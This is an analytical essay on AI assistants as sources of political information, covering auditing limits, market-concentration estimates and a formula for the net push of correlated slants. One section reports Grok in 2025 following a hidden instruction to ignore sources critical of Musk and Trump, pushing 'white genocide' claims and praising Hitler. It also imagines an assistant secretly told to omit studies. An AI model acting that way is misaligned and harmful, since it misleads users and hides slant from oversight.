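Asking a model the same questions repeatedly gives a more precise estimate of its answers, but doesn't show whether those questions are a good measure of its values. Timoneda cites a study by Barmettler in which most models leaned left on political questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. Asking either set of questions another 10,000 times would not resolve that difference or show which set better predicts how a model responds when a voter asks for help with her ballot.

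Auditors also need to test the product that people use. The API is convenient for large experiments, but it may lack the consumer product's system prompt, memory and filters. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to behave differently when there is no system prompt, because it is then probably being used through the API or tested by a business, and is less likely to be talking to an inexperienced user. Anthropic says the most important defaults are those that apply when a system prompt exists but doesn't address the subject. An audit with no system prompt could therefore miss the behaviour that matters most to ordinary users.

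Testing real accounts, as Princeton CITP did with a browser extension, avoids much of this problem but is slower and needs volunteers. It still covers only the questions researchers choose. Only the developer and the users themselves have records of what people actually asked and were told. Anthropic could report how many conversations concerned elections because it had access to them, but outsiders can't take the same sample themselves.

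### Opacity in a different place

Outsiders can read a newspaper's published stories, but they can't see most of the decisions behind them. They can read some of an assistant's rules and test its response to almost any question, but they can't read most of the answers it has given. Teachers are probably the least documented of the four sources, since much of what they say leaves no written record.

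Assistants are probably more opaque to ordinary users than newspapers or textbooks are, because users don't have time to run thousands of tests and have no public record of the answers other people received. A research group with money and technical skill may find an assistant easier to examine than an editor or a teacher. Whether that helps ordinary users depends on researchers testing the right product and publishing the results before an update makes them out of date.

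Updates are particularly hard to track because a change in published rules and a change in behaviour may not happen at the same time. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced new principles for users under 18 less than two months after the October version of the Spec. Anyone can compare dated versions of such a document, but only someone who had saved a model's earlier answers about rents could tell when those answers changed.

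Dragomir divides the parts of these systems by how easily outsiders can observe them. Regulators can already monitor which sources an assistant names and which publishers' sites it may retrieve. Ownership and business partnerships are partly visible. Full training data and the internal alignment processes through which developers shape a model's values are among the hardest parts to observe. He argues that regulators can act on the visible parts while developing disclosure rules for the others. The tenant could then find out whose work informed an answer about rent control sooner than she could find out why the model put housing supply first.

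## How many people control what is said

The public has some protection from slant when many people decide what to say and lean in different directions, even if nobody can check every source. On rent control, for example, one teacher's sympathy for landlords may offset another's for tenants. How well this works depends on how many people decide what each kind of source says and how independent they are of each other.

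### Teachers and newsrooms

The United States has more than 3 million public school teachers, who work for about 13,000 school districts. If each teacher had the same number of students and decided alone what to say about rents, the concentration index would be about 0.0000003. But districts choose textbooks, and states set standards for what students should learn. If the 50 states decided everything, the index, weighted by population, would be about 0.04. The actual index is somewhere between these figures, depending on how closely teachers follow the official material. In a country where one ministry wrote every lesson, the index would be 1.

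Northwestern University's Medill journalism school counts US local news outlets each year. In 2025 it found 8,000 of them, including 5,428 newspapers, according to the Courier-Herald. Fortune (2025) reported from the same study that the country had nearly 42,000 working journalists. Newspapers employed 29 per cent of them, down from 71 per cent two decades earlier.

These numbers are falling. The Los Angeles Times' *As local news deserts grow, nonprofit invests nearly $600 million in journalism* (2026) reports that more than two newspapers closed in the past year for each outlet that opened. The number of counties with no professional local news source rose by 12 per cent to 238.

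There are fewer owners than outlets. Half of the 136 papers that closed in the 14 months before Medill's 2025 report belonged to independent companies with five or fewer papers. According to Axios' *Independent newspapers disappear as private investment firms take over* (2025), this leaves the remaining papers more concentrated among hedge funds and groups backed by private equity. Ownership of local television news is consolidating too, according to the Medill Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026).

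An index for news would require each owner's share of the audience, which these counts don't include. For example, if ten owners had 5 per cent each and thousands of tiny ones shared the rest, the index would be about 0.025.

Local monopolies can exist even when the national index is low. If only one newspaper covers a city's vote on a rent cap, the index for news about that vote is 1. An assistant gives voters there a second source, but it will have little to draw on apart from the newspaper's reporting.

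### Assistants and search engines

Far fewer companies run AI assistants. In October 2026, ChatGPT received 62.9 per cent of US web visits to the seven largest assistants, Gemini 16.5 per cent and Claude 14.8 per cent. Grok, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and DeepSeek shared the remaining 6 per cent. These figures come from *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a report by the marketing agency Momentic based on estimates by the web analytics company Similarweb. The concentration index for these shares is 0.45, equivalent to 2.2 companies of equal size.

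Search is more concentrated. In September 2026 Google had 85.2 per cent of US searches and Bing 9.9 per cent, according to StatCounter figures on the website Colorlib. That gives a concentration index of about 0.74, equivalent to fewer than 1.4 companies of equal size. Search Engine Journal puts Google's share about one percentage point lower, which reduces the index to 0.72.

The figure for assistants depends heavily on what one counts. Apptopia, which tracks mobile apps, estimates that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1 to 45.3 per cent in the year to January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) counts the visits that chatbots send to other websites. Pew Research Center's survey *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) counts people, and one person may use several assistants.

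| What was counted | ChatGPT | Gemini | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| US web visits, October 2026 (Momentic) | 62.9% | 16.5% | 0.45 |
| Worldwide web visits, October 2026 (Momentic) | 56.6% | 24.7% | 0.40 |
| Mobile apps, January 2026 (Fortune) | 45.3% | 25.2% | At least 0.27 |
| Visits sent to websites worldwide, April 2026 (Statcounter) | 76.9% | 9% | At least 0.60 |
| US adults who ever use each one, February 2026 (Pew) | 44% | 24% | 0.23 |

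Calculating an index from Pew's survey requires rescaling the percentages to add up to 100. The result is too low because it counts someone who opened Gemini once the same as someone who uses ChatGPT every day. An index based on web visits is too high because it leaves out Meta AI, which people use inside Meta's own apps, and most use of Copilot, which runs mainly inside Windows and other Microsoft software. The true US figure is therefore probably below 0.45, and assistants are less concentrated than search by every measure in the table.

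The market for assistants is also changing faster than the market for search. In Momentic's worldwide figures, the index fell from 0.56 in October 2025 to 0.40 a year later as Gemini and Claude grew, while Google's share of search stayed close to 90 per cent. But the two markets overlap, because Google also writes the summaries above its search results and runs the second-largest assistant.

Television news was also once concentrated. Eric Levitz writes in Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) that on a typical evening in the 1960s, about 90 per cent of viewers watched the news on ABC, NBC or CBS. If the three had equal audiences, the index was about 0.27, lower than the current figure for web visits to assistants. But those newscasts were a main source of news for much of the country, and very few people say AI is a main source of news for them.

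The fraction of the public's information that comes through assistants matters as much as the assistants' market shares. If that fraction is a, and countless small, independent sources supply the rest, assistants add a² × 0.45 to the index for all sources together. They add about 0.001 if a is 5 per cent and 0.11 if a is 50 per cent, because a tenfold increase in that fraction makes their contribution a hundred times larger.

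### Why independence matters as well as number

The formula used in the first section to estimate how far a group of sources could shift public opinion can be derived in a few steps. Source i has a share sᵢ of the audience and a slant equally likely to be left or right. Each slant has a variance (the square of its standard deviation) of σ², and any two slants have a correlation of r.

The average slant that reaches the public is the sum of all the slants, each multiplied by its source's share. To find its variance, one multiplies this sum by itself, which pairs every source with itself and with every other source. A source paired with itself contributes sᵢ²σ², and these terms add up to Hσ², because H is the sum of the squared shares. Two different sources contribute sᵢsⱼrσ². Since the shares add up to 1, all the products of shares also add up to 1, so the products for different sources add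 up to 1 − H. This gives:

variance of the average slant = σ²[H + r(1 − H)] = σ²[r + (1 − r)H]

The table shows the formula's results for the four sources from the first section, which have 60, 20, 10 and 10 per cent of the audience, and for a million teachers with classes of equal size. The typical net push is the square root of the variance, with σ set at 5 points. All the inputs are illustrative.

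| Sources | H | r | r + (1 − r)H | Typical net push, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four sources | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 | 3.2 |
| Four sources | 0.42 | 0.3 | 0.594 | 3.9 |
| A million teachers | 0.000001 | 0 | 0.000001 | 0.005 |
| A million teachers | 0.000001 | 0.3 | 0.3000007 | 2.7 |

If everyone decides independently, the four sources' typical net push is about 650 times as large as the teachers'. If their decisions have a correlation of 0.3, it is only 1.4 times as large. Adding more teachers would then barely reduce their net push, which can't fall below σ√r, or 2.7 points.

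The formula treats all sources as equally persuasive and describes only the public's average opinion. If landlords read one paper and tenants another, the two papers' influences may cancel out in the average while making their readers' opinions move further apart. The formula also leaves out any predictable lean. If every assistant is known to lean 2 points to the left, that lean adds to the formula's result.

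### What teachers and editors share

There are many teachers, but they are not fully independent of one another. Many attended similar colleges, and teachers in the same state work from the same standards and often the same few textbooks. In the Chinese curriculum reform, new textbooks shifted students' views in a common direction even though thousands of different teachers taught from them.

Newspapers also share material. A small paper may take its story on a state rent bill from a wire service such as the Associated Press, which sells the same reports to many outlets. If fifty papers run the same report, their readers all get one reporter's choice of facts. Staff cuts probably make this more common. Employment at US newspapers fell from 365,460 in 2005 to 91,550, according to Fortune.

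Owners can directly coordinate what their outlets say. In 2018 Sinclair Broadcast Group had news anchors at dozens of its local television stations read the same script, which warned viewers about false and one-sided news in other media. People noticed when someone edited the clips together. Owners' control is limited, though, because readers' politics seem to explain more of a newspaper's slant than its owner does.

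Separate outlets can also shift opinion in the same direction because they cover the same events, as the two newspapers in the Virginia experiment may have done.

Nobody seems to have measured r for American teachers or editors. It is unlikely to be zero, and judging by the table, even a modest correlation matters more than the exact number of teachers. Still, each of a million teachers can disagree with the textbook in class, and some will. An assistant has no equivalent of a teacher who tells her class that she thinks the chapter on rent control is wrong.

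### How alike assistants' answers are

Rival assistants may be less independent than their number suggests, because their developers train them in similar ways. Matthews observes in *Pro-social media* that Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 answer the same questions similarly, with perhaps a few more caveats than Grok. He attributes the similarity to training on very similar text.

MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?* describes an analysis by John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times in which all the major models gave information close to mainstream views on politics and society. The article attributes this partly to chatbots' heavy reliance on sources such as Wikipedia.

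Assistants can give similar answers without sharing a slant. Models are unlikely to differ much on what a picture shows, to use Matthews's example, and two accurate assistants should agree about that. In the formula, r measures whether assistants lean the same way when they could reasonably have leaned differently, for example in whether they start with housing supply or sitting tenants.

The evidence suggests that the models' political leanings are somewhat correlated. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Americans found every major model of late summer 2025 except Gemini noticeably left-leaning. Hall suggests that this may only reflect how new the models are, and that more ideological variety could emerge. In the later study by Stray's group, liberals still liked all five models' default answers better than conservatives did, though only barely for Grok.

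In a test of economic findings, Lee and colleagues similarly found that 17 of 20 models were more accurate on results that fitted pro-government thinking. If each model were independently equally likely to lean either way, at least 17 would lean the same way only about once in 400 tests. But several of the models came from the same developers, and the questions themselves could have pushed all of them the same way.

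The six systems Timoneda tested differed widely on abortion, both in how often they took a position and in which position they took, but they all condemned Nazism. So r may be close to 1 on some subjects and much lower on others. On rent control, assistants probably describe the research similarly and differ more over whether to give a verdict, but this is a guess.

### How single instructions changed Grok's answers

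Shared training gradually makes rival assistants alike, but a change to a system prompt can alter every answer from one assistant within minutes, as happened to Grok several times in 2025.

In February, users asked Grok about its instructions and found one to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and said an employee had added it without approval.

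In May, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to unrelated posts on X. Marc Faddoul, director of the research group AI Forensics, writes in the Taipei Times that the claims were unsubstantiated and that Grok's developer, xAI, blamed "unauthorized modifications". xAI undid the change and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

In July, after another change to its instructions, Grok posted praise of Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Users shared screenshots, and xAI deleted posts, removed the instructions it identified as the cause and apologised. The company said the faulty update had been live for 16 hours.

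Outsiders caught the last two changes quickly because Grok replies to people in public on X and the results were grotesque. The February change was much closer to ordinary slant, since it left out sources without adding anything false. A user reading an affected answer would have had no reason to object, and people discovered the change only because the instruction was visible. If a developer told its assistant to leave out studies that found benefits for sitting tenants and to keep the instruction secret, nobody might notice for months.

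Grok receives 2.6 per cent of US web visits to assistants. A similar change to ChatGPT would affect about 24 times as many visits, but fewer people would see each answer because most ChatGPT conversations are private.

Google, like Musk's company, has changed its assistant's answers for everyone at once. According to an extract from The Atlantic's *the information war will be fought through chatbots*, Google once directed Gemini to prioritise diversity, and Gemini produced images of racially diverse Nazis, which Google presumably did not want either.

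These episodes show that one company can quickly change what its assistant says, but may have poor control over the outcome. Faddoul argues that Grok's supposed errors all seem to match Musk's own views. Yet *AI's Political Architecture* reports that American raters judged Grok the most left-leaning of the major models in late summer 2025, after all three episodes. Grok had ranked second in the same researchers' earlier results. An instruction can easily add a topic or exclude a source, but a lean that comes from training may be much harder to remove.

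A newspaper owner can also change a paper's editorial position with one decision. In February 2025 Jeff Bezos announced that the Washington Post's opinion pages would support personal liberties and free markets every day. But the announcement was public, the opinion editor resigned, and the paper still needs people to write and edit the columns. Changing an AI assistant's system prompt requires the cooperation of far fewer people, perhaps only one.

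### Companies behind the brand names

The table of market shares counts each assistant as a separate decision-maker, but some depend on each other. Dragomir divides the infrastructure behind automated answers into five layers: training data, models, computing power, interfaces and alignment, by which he means the policies and training that steer a model's behaviour. One company may own the interface, another the model and a third the data centres. He argues that research on media ownership, which examines who owns which outlet, misses much of this.

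His example is the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, which they revised in April 2026. Microsoft remained OpenAI's main cloud partner and kept a licence to its models and products until 2032. Microsoft has built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models. If Copilot followed OpenAI's defaults, the two would count as one source, and the index from Pew's survey would rise from 0.23 to 0.34. But Microsoft adds its own instructions and filters, so the right figure is probably between 0.23 and 0.34.

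Assistants also depend on search indexes to retrieve fresh information from the web. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust, and the Future of the Marketplace of Ideas* argues that control of these indexes could become a bottleneck for all assistants, because Google has by far the best index and Gemini has automatic access to it. OpenAI asked Google for similar access and Google refused, according to the court in the US government's case against Google's search monopoly. The court also found that Microsoft would need 17.5 years to gather the query and click data that Google collects in 13 months.

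The essay reports an October 2025 test of this, which used questions about the assassination of the political commentator Charlie Kirk a month earlier. Gemini's answers reflected his death, while ChatGPT and Claude answered as if he were alive. But both can search the web through other engines, so the result may depend more on whether they ran a search than on whose index they could use.

If many assistants did use Google's index, and Google moved a tenants' union's page from the first page of results to the third, that page could disappear from all their answers. Google's refusal to share the index gives it an advantage over its rivals, but also keeps their sources more independent of Google. The essay proposes that lawmakers require Google to share the index on fair terms, which would help competition between assistants but could make their answers more alike.

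Dependence on the same few websites could have a similar effect, since assistants send visitors to a narrower range of news sites than search engines do.

### The case against a few powerful firms

Research on media pluralism, the tradition from which Dragomir writes, starts from the idea that the power to shape public opinion is a form of political power. A few people who hold most of that power can undermine self-government without breaking any law. On this view, this concentration is dangerous even if they have not yet used their power. A developer whose AI assistant treats rent control fairly this year could change its policy next year, and citizens would have no vote on the change.

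Faddoul is less worried about AI systems that escape human control than about "a handful of self-interested parties" that decide what a growing share of the population learns. He thinks chatbots make the problem worse than social media did, because Facebook and Google chose which articles people saw, while an assistant writes the account itself. He points out that an assistant's owner can intervene at every stage of building it, from training data to safety filters. Musk, for example, launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia, in October 2025 as an "anti-woke" alternative to Wikipedia and a source of training data for Grok.

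The argument from power depends on assistants becoming an important source of political information, which they are not yet for most people. It does not depend on evidence that assistants persuade people strongly, since even weak persuasion could decide a close vote if it reached enough people. The argument also applies at least as well to Google's search engine, which has had a larger share of a larger market for two decades.

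### The case for a common factual centre

Levitz sees some advantages in concentrated influence over public opinion. In his account, the three television networks gave Americans a shared set of facts and a good deal of trust in mainstream institutions. Cable and then the internet spread influence much more widely, which exposed elites' blind spots but also helped extremists and cranks reach large audiences. He thinks AI could partly reverse this by giving experts more influence.

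He gives three reasons: models converge on a shared, largely accurate picture of reality, they have persuaded people to give up false beliefs, and AI companies have an economic incentive to provide accurate information, unlike social media companies. A business that pays for an assistant wants correct figures from it, whereas a social network earns money from attention whether or not a post is true.

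Matthews makes a similar distinction between "converging" media, which bring people's ideas of reality closer together, and "diverging" media, which drive them apart. A small example of convergence comes from X, where users ask Grok thousands of times a day whether a post is true, according to The Argument's *Are you there Grok?*. In one day, Grok confirmed that heating and cooling companies add huge mark-ups to refrigerant, and rejected a claim that Keir Starmer and Bill Gates were trying to eliminate livestock by 2030. People who disagree about politics can read the same reply beneath a post.

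The experiments on conspiracy theories support the second of Levitz's reasons, and in trials by Luettgau and colleagues, chatbots taught people about as much as search engines did. The third reason is plausible for ordinary factual questions but weaker for framing, because a customer who wants accurate figures on rents may not care, or even notice, which group an answer mentions first.

Levitz concedes that the old consensus had serious faults. The networks relied heavily on officials and credentialed experts, and he writes that the same media environment helped the US government wage a barbaric war based on lies. Many independent sources are less likely to all be wrong together. If all the leading assistants learned from the same outdated studies of rent control, their agreement would make the mistake harder to spot.

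Much of this dispute depends on the kind of question being asked. If everyone who asks how rent control affects construction gets the same accurate account of the research, few people have a reason to complain. Whether a city should accept less construction to protect its current tenants is a question of values, and giving everyone the same answer would reflect the priorities of whoever trained the models. An assistant could give everyone the same facts and leave the judgment to them, but it would still have to choose which facts to emphasize.

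### Whether competition will disperse control

The falling index for assistants suggests that competition is already having an effect. ChatGPT's share of worldwide web visits fell from about 76 to 53 per cent in a year, according to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026), although Momentic's later figures show a recovery to 56.6 per cent.

Having more companies would disperse control much less if their models leaned the same way. Five equal companies would lower the index from 0.45 to 0.20. If the correlation between assistants is 0.8 and σ is 5 points, that change reduces the typical net push only from 4.7 to 4.6 points. With a correlation of zero, it would reduce the push from 3.4 to 2.2 points.

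Companies might give their assistants a political slant to attract customers. Hall describes two possible markets, one in which many models compete on ideology and one in which a few large models are designed to appear neutral. The television networks of the 1960s avoided unusual opinions because each wanted the largest possible audience, and a company that sells one assistant to supporters of both parties has a similar reason to stay near the centre. When cable made smaller audiences profitable, Fox News and MSNBC offered more partisan coverage. Assistants could also become more partisan, which would give more people a say in the slant of answers but might drive users further apart.

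Demand for partisan assistants may be limited. In Hall's research, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave the highest quality ratings to answers that raters found unslanted. But people don't always choose what they rate highly in a survey, and partisans still preferred a slant towards their own side to one against it.

Models with published weights could spread control further. A tenants' union could download one, train it on its own research and offer members an assistant that no large developer could alter later. So could a university or a landlords' association. But a downloaded model starts with whatever its developer trained into it, and most small organisations would change only the system prompt. A thousand assistants built on one open model might then share most of its slant. These assistants would also have little effect if people kept using the default assistant on their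 phone.

### Pressure from governments

Governments can reduce the independence of companies they do not own. The Trump administration has tried to require AI to be "free from ideological bias", and Hall warns that without a way to define or measure bias, such efforts could become censorship. A developer that depends on government contracts may change its assistant's answers before anyone orders it to. According to Faddoul, Apple revised its AI training instructions after Trump's second inauguration so that its models would not label his supporters "radical" or "extreme".

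In China the pressure is much more direct. Faddoul writes that Chinese chatbots' filters censor all references to the Tiananmen Square massacre. Several companies offer assistants there, but this makes no difference on that subject because the assistants all treat it in almost the same way.

Regulation can also aim to widen the range of views. From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required US broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views, partly because broadcast frequencies were scarce. Critics said stations responded by avoiding controversy altogether. A similar rule for assistants might make their answers about rent control fairer to tenants and landlords, or it might lead developers to have them refuse such questions. It would also give the government some say in which views count as contrasting.
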